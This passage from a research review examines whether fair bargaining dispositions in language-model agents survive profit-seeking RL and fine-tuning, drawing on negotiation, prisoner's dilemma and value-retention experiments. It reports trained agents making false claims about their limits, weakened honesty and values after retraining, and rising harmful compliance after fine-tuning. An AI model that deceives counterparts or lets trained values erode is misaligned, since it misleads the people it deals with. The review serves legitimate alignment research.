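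The pair also closed fewer deals. Self-play reduced the two sides' combined profit, but the size of the loss is unclear. The paper's main text puts it at up to 0.14 of the surplus, while the appendix gives 0.08 for self-play and attributes a loss of 0.14 to the jointly trained seller facing an original buyer.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between deployers, both sides lose when both send hard agents. Here the losses were uneven. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, self-play raised the seller's average profit by 0.15 of the surplus and cut the buyer's by 0.22. That result might suit a company that only sells, but one that buys and sells equally often would lose about 0.035 of the surplus per negotiation.

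### A buyer trained on 802 products

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and followed its behaviour throughout. A verifiable reward is one that a program can calculate from the outcome, without a human or AI judge. With a buyer's budget of B, a seller's cost of C and a final price of P, the reward was:

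R = (B − P) / |B − C|

A failed negotiation scored 0. The buyer scored −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the format. In some sales the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so any deal gave a negative reward and the buyer learned to walk away. The researchers used 802 real products for training and kept another 128 for testing. Training ran for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each, or about 31,000 in total. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and software prevented it from selling below cost.

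Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its budget. In one test it had $56 to spend on a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. It opened at $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer then offered its full $56, which earned it nothing. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller it could go no higher. They settled at $30. The buyer's reward was 0.79, which is the $26 it saved divided by the $32.76 between its budget and the seller's cost.

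The system prompt told the buyer to spend as little as possible both before and after training. With the prompt alone, the model still paid its full budget in that test. It followed the instruction only after training changed its weights.

The buyer did not simply become tougher at a steady rate:

- In iterations 0 to 12, it learned to open much lower and captured more of the surplus.
- In iterations 12 to 20, its openings were so low that sellers kept walking away. The deal rate reached its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising.
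- In iterations 20 to 30, it raised its openings slightly and deals recovered.
- In iterations 30 to 60, it lowered its openings again, but talked for longer and still closed about 90% of deals.

If a deployer ran out of money at iteration 15, its agent would therefore bargain harder than the original and often fail to reach a deal. The earlier two-offer calculation cannot produce this pattern because it gives a hard offer a fixed average reward. In a real negotiation, the reward for a low opening offer depends on what the agent does next, which it was still learning.

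Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, based mainly on conversations growing longer while deals held up, and on some transcripts. The seller may have been yielding to persistence rather than to the arguments, and a test with numbers only would help show which. Some of the buyer's persuasion also relied on false claims, such as that $30 was its limit, but the researchers did not measure honesty.

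The next table gives the results on the test products against two sellers: the model the buyer had trained against and GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. The average reward counts failed negotiations as zero.

| Buyer | Deals with the familiar seller | Average reward | Deals with GPT-5.4 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 0.01 | 61% | −0.27 |
| After training | 92% | 0.77 | 75% | 0.41 |
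| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92% | 0.40 | 91% | 0.18 |

Against the familiar seller, training raised the deal rate and increased the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from 24% to 84%. The trained buyer could bargain harder and still reach more deals partly because the original buyer was so poor at reaching them. Despite the extra deals, sellers' average gain, counting failed negotiations as zero, fell from about 56% of the surplus to 15%.

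The results against the stronger seller better show what happens when a deployer replaces a capable general model with a trained bargainer. The trained agent captured about 23 percentage points more of the available surplus than GPT-5.4 did as the buyer, while the seller's share fell by about 39 points. The remaining 16 points were lost in failed negotiations. The deployer still gains substantially, so it has little reason to care about the lost deals.

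Pressure from the seller did not restore the old behaviour. When the seller begged for a better price, the trained buyer's average reward fell only from 0.77 to 0.70, although its deal rate dropped to 77%. It earned 0.50 against an insulting seller. Against a seller told to refuse nearly everything, it earned 0.12, while GPT-5.4 earned about zero.

Unlike Miceli-Barone and colleagues, these researchers used no KL penalty, so in theory the original model's habits could delay the change but not prevent it. Within 12 iterations, opening offers were much lower.

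### A seller that faces trained buyers

The buyer in that study trained against a fairly weak seller. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a new seller against that trained buyer. The seller negotiated with three copies of the buyer at once, each with a different hidden budget, and had only seven messages to divide among them. Its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the product's list price, capped at 1, with a penalty of −1 for offering to sell below cost.

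The seller did not go through a deadlock during training as the buyer had. During the first 12 steps it mostly learned not to sell at a loss, which it had been doing in about a quarter of negotiations. By step 30 it was closing deals in 62% of negotiations, up from 46%, but at prices barely above cost. It began to bargain hard only after that, and its share of the gap in completed deals rose from about 15% to 68% by step 72. Training for profit therefore does not always cause an early phase of failed deals. Whether it does may depend on how naive the agent is at the start and how much resistance it meets.

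The researchers also tested the seller in an unfamiliar market with five buyers, less predictable budgets and several versions of the trained buyer. The shares in this table are for completed deals only.

| Seller | Deals, three buyers | Share of the gap | Deals, five unfamiliar buyers | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 5% | 74% | 19% |
| After training | 83% | 70% | 71% | 77% |
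| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 68% | 18% | 95% | 42% |

The trained seller closed more deals than any of the 12 other models tested in the familiar market, but fewer than most of them in the unfamiliar one. It still had the highest average reward in the unfamiliar market, 0.54 against 0.40 for GPT-5.1. A study that reported only profit would miss that the seller closed relatively few deals there, which matters to anyone concerned about bargaining failure.

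Some of the seller's profit came from choosing its customer. When there were three buyers, it made 99.5% of its deals with the buyer with the largest budget, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1. Its high share of the gap is therefore partly a result of better search, and overstates how much harder it haggled with any one buyer.

In the earlier game, sending a hard agent is the best choice whatever the other side does if fewer than 40% of talks between hard agents fail. Talks between agents prompted to be disagreeable almost always failed. But when the trained seller met trained buyers, only 17% of negotiations in the familiar market and 29% in the unfamiliar one ended without a deal. The seller could turn to another buyer when one refused, so two trained agents alone would probably fail more often. Even so, RL seems able to produce hard agents that can reach deals with each other, which makes conciliatory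 agents less attractive to deployers.

### What the reward and the learning rule teach

Training agents for profit does not always make them tougher bargainers. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the models to hold out for good terms, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. RL against a fixed leading model then raised the number of deals again but reversed much of the gain in surplus. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and foolishly accepting.

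Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing durability, because it put a trained disposition through a second round of training. The disposition was toughness, and it weakened because the second reward favoured closing deals. The direction of change depended on what the second round rewarded, and there is no sign that hard bargaining is naturally more durable than soft bargaining.

The same study gives deployers another reason to avoid an accommodating agent. In 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, the one that opened aggressively and then conceded at a measured pace had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. The most accommodating model had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate when it was the buyer. With only five models, other differences between them could explain this ranking, but the result contradicts the simple idea that concessions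 lead to more agreements.

How an algorithm treats the other agent also matters. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly divide items worth more to one player than to the other. Suppose each round has 10 coins, each worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and the roles swap every round. If the players always let whoever values the coins more take them all, each earns 100 points over two rounds. If both always demand everything and get half, each earns 50 + 5 = 55.

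The researchers trained several open models with ordinary RL, rewarding each agent for its own points. The models were cooperative at first, but in both this kind of game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all ended up with roughly the payoffs that greedy play would produce. The trained agents could also exploit leading commercial models. This is probably the clearest evidence that a cooperative tendency in a released model does not survive ordinary training for individual gain, although nobody had deliberately trained the models to cooperate for the experiment.

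An algorithm called Advantage Alignment did better with the same individual rewards. It adds a term to each update that reinforces actions that help the other player if the agent has done better than expected so far, and actions that hurt the other player if it has done worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned tit for tat, which means cooperating but answering betrayal with betrayal. In the division games they cooperated with cooperative players and resisted greedy ones.

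A deployer that expects to deal with the same partners repeatedly might choose such a method out of self-interest. The method would not help in the price negotiations described above, where each sale was separate and the agents did not remember earlier ones. The caterer buys from the same supplier every month, so its situation is closer to the repeated game, but it would benefit only if it simulated the whole relationship in training.

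### Constant-sum games and spite

Training for profit could also make an agent spiteful, meaning willing to give something up to make someone else worse off. The concern is greatest with constant-sum games, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In these games, an agent that wants more for itself and an agent that wants less for its opponent behave identically and earn the same rewards, so training cannot favour one motive over the other.

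The Center on Long-Term Risk, which publishes DiGiovanni's work on safe Pareto improvements, reported in December 2025 that it had studied whether RL on constant-sum games generalizes to spitefulness. It had not published the results then, and they appear in neither the 2026 entries in its list of research nor its *Summer Update 2026*, in which the group says it is narrowing its work on AI characters to malevolent ones. It therefore remains an open question whether such training makes language models spiteful.

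If a price negotiation can fail, it is not constant-sum, because both sides get nothing when it does. An agent that cares only about its own profit will accept 10 cents of a dollar if the alternative is nothing, while a spiteful one might refuse in order to deny the other side 90 cents. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer shows no sign of spite, since it reached deals at a high rate. The sellers trained by Miceli-Barone and colleagues are harder to interpret, because in some conditions they hurt buyers and apparently earned less themselves. They most likely applied a lesson from one condition where it did not fit. A direct test for spite would be to offer them a choice between a deal that pays them slightly more and one that leaves the buyer much worse off.

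Removing every tendency to punish would also remove an AI's ability to deter others, which tit for tat depends on. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an earlier report from the Center, looks for punishment policies that preserve this ability without encouraging vengefulness.

Developers may use constant-sum training for reasons unrelated to bargaining. *SPIRAL* found that models improved by up to 10% on reasoning tests after playing tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. If such training encourages spite, a model could become spiteful before any deployer receives it.

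### The missing comparison

All of these experiments measure how much a released model changed after profit training. None of them gave the same training to a copy that had first been trained to be fair, so their results can't be used to calculate a retained advantage or to tell whether earlier fairness training would have reduced the large price shifts.

The problem is worse because these agents were bad at bargaining before training. Liu and colleagues' buyer began with 24% of the surplus in completed deals, so the first 26 percentage points of its improvement brought it closer to an equal split, and only the next 34 took it beyond one. The untrained salt buyer opened by bidding its entire budget. Training that corrects incompetence may work much faster than training that has to overcome a well-practised habit of proposing and defending fair terms.

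The trained models were also small. The three price-negotiation studies that trained agents with profit as the only goal used models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and two of the studies used the same base model. Larger models may learn hard bargaining from fewer examples, or they may retain their developers' training for longer. The good results of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 before any such training don't show how either would respond to it.

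*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment that would provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers would use human feedback to train an open model to respect a rule, then reward it only for completing its task. They would also train a model in the opposite order. They would count the rounds of task training it takes to reverse the model's disposition and the rounds before it first breaks the rule.

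The paper's theory predicts that these two numbers will be very different. For an idealized learner that weights all its observations equally, reversing a disposition formed by n observations takes about n contrary ones, but the median time to the first violation grows only as √(2n log 2). For a disposition formed by 10,000 observations, that median is about 118 contrary observations. If a language model trained to bargain fairly behaved like this, suppliers would start to receive occasional hard offers when the deployer's training was only about 1% of the way to reversing the disposition, long before average prices changed much.

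## Experiments with fine-tuning on examples

A deployer can also train its agent on examples, such as transcripts from the caterer's best human buyer, without simulating thousands of sales. Recent experiments give direct evidence that a few hundred or a few thousand examples can make a released model concede far more or far less. As with the experiments on profit training, none measured a retained advantage.

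Examples can teach an agent to haggle over prices. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models that learned to bargain through fine-tuning on examples followed by RL, including in sales like those in Craigslist's classified ads. The original model often opened with reasonable offers but tended to make large concessions after a refusal. Fine-tuning on examples taught it to open below its target price. RL then lowered its opening offers further and slowed its concessions. After RL, the model also used phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" more often, in 13% of its messages.

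The same method can make agents more accommodating. Bergemann and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Chatterjee and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama models on artificial dialogues and found that the models' negotiations became fairer and ended in agreement more often.

### A game of asking for money and holding it

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler situation, in which one agent has $100 and another asks for it. The requester is raising money for a person in need or a group in a humanitarian crisis. It may appeal to emotion or logic, but may not threaten or deceive. The holder is told that it won the money in a lottery and may donate or invest if that seems reasonable, but should prioritize keeping as much as possible. Each agent has up to ten turns, and a separate model records any amount the holder commits to give.

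Fifteen agents played each other in 1,049 games. Every agent played both roles, holding the money in some games and asking for it in others. The researchers calculated how much of the variance in the amount transferred depended on which agent was in each role. They repeated the calculation without the few most extreme agents, in case those agents had produced most of the difference.

| Agents included | Variance explained by the holder | Variance explained by the requester |
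|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 47% | 2% |
| Without three holders that never lost a game | 41% | 3% |
| Without two agents fine-tuned to persuade | 29% | 2% |
| Without either group | 22% | 4% |

The extreme agents account for more than half of the holder's share. Without them, the holder still matters about five times as much as the requester, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.4 to 8.9. The game also gives the holder unusual power, because it can keep all its money by refusing every request, whereas a caterer whose agent refused every request would have no rice.

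Holders rarely conceded gradually. They gave nothing in 47% of games, everything in 11%, and more than half but not all of the money in only 3%. The size of the first gift predicted later giving. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50.

Holders that refused the opening request more often tended to lose less overall (rank correlation −0.73). This resembles Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training is concentrated in the first few words of an answer, although here the opening is a whole turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, refused only 27% of opening requests and still gave away just 11% of its money, because its first gifts were small.

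All the holders had the same instructions, yet Claude Opus 4.6 gave away 30% of its money, GPT-5.4 gave away 12% and Grok 4 gave away less than 1%. Some of this variation may reflect how strictly each model follows an instruction to keep money, rather than how generous it would otherwise be. The researchers did not try a neutral prompt, which would have helped separate the two.

### Sales data that made an agent give money away

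Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned one of the agents, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 persuasive dialogues about subjects such as charity, health and finance. A company that wanted a better sales or fundraising assistant might use similar data. The assistant did the persuading in every dialogue, so the training data contained almost no examples of it declining a request. They then compared the fine-tuned model with the original in the tournament.

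| Qwen3-8B as the holder | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $100 it gave away | 12% | 84% |
| Chance that it gave something on its first turn | 14% | 71% |
| Average gift on its first turn | $4.71 | $29.78 |
| Games in which it kept more than half | 90% | 14% |

The model does not seem to have become much more persuasive in return. As a requester, it raised 19.8% of the holder's money on average, compared with 9.1% for the original. But technical failures ended 35 of the original's 70 requester games on the first turn, and the researchers counted those as raising nothing. Without those games, the original's average is about 18%.

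Ordinary sales data can therefore change an agent's concessions in a direction the deployer never intended. A deployer that trained its agent this way to win customers could find that it also hands out refunds and discounts too easily. This might not help a developer that wants deployed agents to be conciliatory, because an agent that gives away most of its budget on request is so easy to exploit that its deployer would probably retrain it.

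The researchers attribute the change to the lack of refusals in the data. The short empathetic opening they added to most of the assistant's turns may also have contributed, since a holder that begins by expressing sympathy may be more likely to go on to give a gift. To find out, they would have needed a second set of dialogues that either included refusals or left out the added openings.

The comparison is also imperfect because the original model ran on a commercial service, while the fine-tuned one ran locally in a compressed form, which can alter behaviour. That seems unlikely to explain a rise of 71 percentage points, but it may have contributed. The researchers also used the same data to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which then gave away 43% of its money. Its original version was not in the tournament, so it is unclear how much of that was due to the training.

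### Teaching a small model to refuse

In a second experiment, Sadab and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to hold on to its money. They used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The examples were 842 replies from games in which the requester got nothing, all written by Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two of the holders that never lost.

Before this training, the small model gave away 95% of its money, and its games lasted 2.4 turns on average. Afterwards it gave away 1% and kept the full $100 in 98% of games. The researchers also trained the same model as a requester, using 595 replies from successful games. It then raised 68% of the money from unfamiliar holders, up from 44%, but only 2% from the newly trained holder.

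This before-and-after comparison was cleaner because it used the same compressed model with its adapter switched on and off. But it covers one small model, one training run and 48 matched pairs of games, all against two requesters built from that same model. The test also used the same instructions as the training examples. An agent that has learned to refuse donations under one prompt might not resist a supplier's price under another.

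Hardness was about as easy to install as to remove, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and the distillation used a learning rate more than three times as high. Still, 842 replies is a small amount of data. If the caterer's human buyer sends five messages per negotiation, about 170 negotiations would provide as many. Bargaining probably takes more varied examples to learn than keeping money in this game, where the holder can refuse every time. The caterer's agent has to learn to refuse $1.80 and accept $1.40.

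### Why safety tests would miss these changes

Safety tests for fine-tuned models usually measure how often the model complies with harmful requests. In the $100 game, the request for a donation is legitimate, and the model can reasonably agree or refuse. A model that gives away its whole budget could therefore still refuse to help build a weapon, and the harder model could score just as well on these tests. Sadab and colleagues base this argument on what such tests measure and do not report running any on their own models.

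Testing how well an agent persuades would not reveal the problem either, because the fifteen agents' win rates as requesters were almost uncorrelated with their win rates as holders (0.14).

The researchers suggest giving an agent a plausible opening request in the role it will have and recording whether it concedes anything. Twenty first turns per agent let them rank the holders by their later losses almost as well as half of the tournament's games did. The caterer could similarly quote its retrained agent twenty high prices and read its first replies. For real haggling, the caterer should also check what happens after a refusal, because the original model in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* often opened sensibly and then gave way. A test of first turns alone could have missed that weakness.

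### Training towards a stated set of preferences

Researchers have also used fine-tuning to give a model specific economic preferences. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu summarize a 2025 experiment they ran with Amit Dhanda on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model.

The original GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it cooperated 97% of the time when moving first and cooperated in return 98% of the time, compared with 30% and 31% for people. Changing the payoffs made little difference. It still cooperated at high rates when prompts described a self-interested player, so this tendency largely survived instructions. However, two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same dilemma.

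The researchers summarized each player's behaviour with a utility function, which scores a strategy by how much the player values its likely results:

u = (1 − κ) × A + κ × B − α × E − β × G

- A is the player's expected payoff, given what it believes the other player will do.
- B is the payoff it would expect if the other player used the same strategy.
- E is the average amount by which the other player comes out ahead, counting zero when it does not.
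- G is the average amount by which the player itself comes out ahead, counted in the same way.

The weight α measures envy, β measures guilt, and κ measures what the researchers call Kantian concern, after Kant's principle that people should act on rules they would want everyone to follow.

Leaving κ aside, an agent negotiating over a fixed sum prefers an equal split to any larger share for itself if β is above 0.5, and wants as much as it can get if β is below 0.5. Suppose it can take a share s of 100, where s is more than 50. Its utility is then s − β(2s − 100), and an equal split is worth 50. The difference is (s − 50)(1 − 2β), which is negative when β is above 0.5. The estimate of β for the original GPT-4o was 0.61.

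To change these preferences, the researchers wrote 400 training examples for a self-interested agent, with all three weights at zero, and 400 for a moral agent, with κ at 0.5 and the other weights at zero. Each example gave a prisoner's dilemma with its own payoffs, then step-by-step reasoning and the best strategy for that agent. In one example, the first player gets 81 if both players cooperate and 34 if it cooperates alone. It believes that 28% of players answer cooperation with cooperation, so cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 on average, while betraying is worth 43.72. The self-interested agent should therefore cooperate when it moves first, but betray a cooperative partner when it moves second, because it then gets 90 instead of 81.

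After the training, the researchers estimated the weights again from the agents' choices.

| Weight | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Kantian concern (κ) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

(In their later summary, Chen and colleagues give the original model's guilt as 0.67 and its envy as 0.18, without explaining the difference.)

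Fine-tuning succeeded where the prompts had failed. The self-interested agent's guilt fell well below the threshold of 0.5, and it stopped repaying cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But it kept about 36% of the original guilt estimate, even though its training examples were based on a guilt of zero. The moral agent kept about 73%. Some of OpenAI's training may have survived, or 400 examples may have been too few to teach the new behavior fully. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a copy of GPT-4o that lacked the original tendency.

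The new agents were also inconsistent. The self-interested agent's estimated Kantian concern rose, although its training examples contained none. It always cooperated when it moved first, even though betrayal would have earned it more given its stated predictions of how others would act. The researchers suspect it copied this from the training data, which included many cases where cooperating first was the best choice.

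A more serious problem is that in the ultimatum game, the closest of their games to bargaining, the fine-tuned agents often rejected low offers that their utility functions implied they should accept. One player could offer an equal or an unequal split of 100, and the payoffs indicate that a rejection left the other player with 10. A self-interested agent should therefore accept anything above 10. The agent trained to be self-interested always accepted 40, but it accepted 25 only 24% of the time and never accepted 15. GPT-4o accepted 15 in 54% of cases before fine-tuning. The moral agent's utility function implies accepting every offer, but it accepted 15 only 2% of the time.

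Training an agent for self-interest in one game thus made it turn down money in another. If the caterer's agent behaved like this, it would reject suppliers whose prices were unattractive but still better than the alternative. Confusion is a more likely explanation than spite, because the trained agent's choices fitted its beliefs poorly elsewhere.

Some effects did carry over in the intended direction. In a simulated market with two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.93. Pairs of original GPT-4o agents charged prices between the two. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, pairs of moral agents often charged slightly less than 1.47, while the self-interested agents' prices were scattered around that level. Each pairing had only three runs per prompt.

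The moral agent also became much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its score on one test rose from 0.22 to 0.84. A deployer that ran only this test would see a safer model but miss the change in how it bargains.

### Reversing a trained strategy

A stricter test of durability is to train a disposition and then try to reverse it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this with RL in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, using a very small model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got 4 and the other got nothing.

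The researchers compared several rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own points, and the utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points. A rule-based reward was −3 when the model betrayed an opponent that had just cooperated and 0 otherwise. With the selfish reward, the model learned to betray almost every time, even against an opponent that played tit for tat. This was short-sighted because constant betrayal earns 1 point a round against such an opponent, while constant cooperation earns 3.

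In the reversal experiment, the model trained for 500 episodes with the selfish reward and then for 500 with one of the moral rewards. The second phase partly undid the selfish strategy. The model still cooperated less than models trained for 1,000 episodes with a moral reward alone, but those models had twice as much moral training. It would be fairer to compare it with those models after their first 500 episodes.

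Later tests gave mixed evidence about whether any selfishness remained. Tennant and colleagues write that the reversed models played much like the purely moral ones, but also report that the reversed models fell further short of the moral standards. In another test, they described an opponent's last move without giving payoffs. Models trained only on the rule tended to reciprocate cooperation, while those first trained to be selfish tended to reciprocate betrayal. The effects of the earlier training may therefore have persisted in situations that the second phase did not cover.

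The researchers did not test the opposite order, moral rewards first and then selfish ones, which a deployer that wants harder bargaining would use. Their result shows that a trained strategy can be largely reversed in a small model, but a moral strategy might be easier or harder to reverse than a selfish one.

They also tested whether the strategies carried over to four other games with new names for the moves. Models trained on the rule almost never betrayed an opponent that had just cooperated. Models trained on combined points almost always cooperated, even in a game where both players would get 4 points each by choosing the move labelled as betrayal and 1 point each by cooperating. These models had apparently learned to choose one kind of move rather than to maximize the total.

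Part of that habit depended on how the game looked. When the researchers restored the original names but swapped their meanings, the selfish model appeared moral and the moral models looked worse. Reversing the rows and columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. If a developer trains fairness on one negotiation format, its model might likewise stop offering fair terms when a deployer presents prices in a different layout.

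More recent work suggests that the choice of training game matters. *Pedagogical Games* reports that a model trained only on numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings when those games were repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect, and the games had to be about as complex as the model could handle. Price negotiations usually involve two parties, so a developer that trains a model only on them may produce a disposition that does not extend far beyond them.

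## Experiments on whether other trained values outlast later training

None of the bargaining experiments gave the same further training to a fairness-trained model and a control. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with other values, such as honesty, safety and compassion for animals. Their results apply to bargaining only by analogy, because a model that stays honest after retraining may still learn to hold out for a lower price. The results still give some idea of which kinds of later training a value survives.

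### Fairness as one of fifteen traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to hold values that included fairness. They described fifteen "beneficial traits" and twelve settings, and had a language model write realistic conversations that combined a trait with a setting. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and the model was rewarded for meeting them. These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix. A control model received the same amount of training on the standard mix alone.

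One trait, "universalizable fairness", means applying standards that would still look fair if the parties changed places. Another, "de-escalatory firmness", means handling conflict calmly without giving in or escalating it. The model probably practised some bargaining, because the descriptions of two settings, business and multi-agent games, mention negotiation, but the researchers did not measure how it negotiates.

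On new conversations about fairness, the control scored 0.532 and the trait-trained model scored 0.764. The gap was about the same when the researchers counted only conversations that neither model refused. They published no separate score for de-escalatory firmness, which is closer to a fairness-robust disposition. That trait could matter more than the fairness trait in a negotiation, because two agents with the fairness trait could each insist on a different standard and get no deal. For example, the midpoint and last year's contract price might both still look fair if the caterer and the supplier changed places.

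A developer may not need many examples of negotiation to influence how a model negotiates. In one version of the experiment, all the beneficial conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, including deception and cheating at coding tasks. The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations, because the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests when the researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness.

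### Harmful prompts and harmful retraining

Jagadeesh and colleagues then used instructions to try to push both models towards bad behaviour. The table gives average scores on five tests of health and mental health advice, where higher is better.

| Instructions | Control | Trait-trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Persona that gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
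| Persona that gives forbidden mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 |
| Persona that gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 |

The bad medical persona lowered the control's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The gap between them more than tripled, for a retained advantage of about 320%. Most of the training's benefit appeared only under pressure, so a test with the standard prompt alone would have missed it. A developer that tested its fairness training only with neutral instructions could likewise wrongly conclude that the training had done little.

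However, the trained model may not resist a deployer's request for lower prices. The careful persona helped both models about equally, so the training had not made the model ignore instructions in general. The researchers want models to keep following legitimate instructions, and paying less for rice is a legitimate aim. A model trained this way might resist a prompt to lie about the caterer's limit but still obey one to open at $1.05. The training also covered health, so the test does not show how well the model resists bad instructions on unfamiliar subjects.

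The researchers also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and measured how far their scores fell.

| Test | Loss in the comparison model | Loss in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

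On the two health tests, the trait-trained model's scores fell 80% as much as the comparison model's on average, but on the other three they fell only 28% as much. It learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the comparison model did, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the trait-trained model was compared with the model from before any of this RL, not with the control that had received the same amount of standard RL. Unlike that earlier model, the trait-trained model had both practised the beneficial traits and been through a great deal of ordinary RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of RL might entrench a model's behaviour whatever the reward. The experiment cannot show how much of the advantage from trait training survives fine-tuning until someone fine-tunes the control in the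 same way.

Even with that doubt, the pattern is discouraging for a developer that wants fair bargaining to last. If the caterer trains its agent to concede less, the training targets bargaining directly, as the training here targeted medical advice. The agent would presumably lose most of its fairness in setting prices and keep more of its good conduct elsewhere. For example, it might still report honestly to the caterer. It would be less likely to stay honest with the supplier, since the agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit also became less honest about their own limits.

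### Unrelated training

Many deployers retrain a model for reasons unrelated to its values. Tice and colleagues tested the effect of such retraining on the models they had pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI systems. After post-training, they trained those models and the controls on 1.86 million further conversations, about 728 million tokens, of Python coding and multiple-choice questions. Each model chose misaligned actions about as often as before. None of them drifted back towards its behaviour at the end of pretraining, although elasticity would predict such a drift.

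The choice of later data probably helped, because code has little to do with how an AI system should behave. The extra training also gave the models continued practice with the multiple-choice format used to test misalignment.

A different kind of unrelated training did more damage to trained values. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of text. For some models, they inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents. Each reflection applied a written constitution of 35 articles, on matters such as honesty and autonomy, to the text before it. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in mid-training, and a control not at all. All of them then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which an assistant expressed the constitution's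 values. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the model trained on reflections throughout pretraining chose the answer that fitted the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the control.

Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. Values weakened in every model, both on this test and in moral dilemmas about AI risk, but the models with early reflections still scored higher than the others. Before the chemistry training, about 2% of plainly worded harmful requests got a harmful answer in at least one of five attempts. Afterwards, 20% to 60% did, and early reflections gave no clear protection against this increase.

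Part of the apparent loss of values was a failure to answer in the test's format. The chemistry examples had taught the models to answer in sentences, but the test required a single letter. The model with early reflections scored only 40.1% when graded on the letter. When the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer, it scored between 55% and 57%, depending on the wording, and they used a method of this kind for their published comparison. Similarly, if retraining changes how a bargaining agent writes its prices, a program that reads its offers might miss a price and record a refusal to deal.

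In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) measured at several points how much later training a value can withstand. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as normal good practice, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training that did not concern animals, and scored them on a test of reasoning about animal welfare.

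| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

After 5,000 examples, the document-trained model's lead had shrunk to about 1%. Both copies had learned compassion, so this gap compares two ways of teaching the value, not a model that learned it with one that didn't. Nearly a third of the narrowing came from improvement in the other copy. Practice at answering questions appears to raise scores on this test whatever a model's values are, since ordinary instruction training raised an untreated base model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%.

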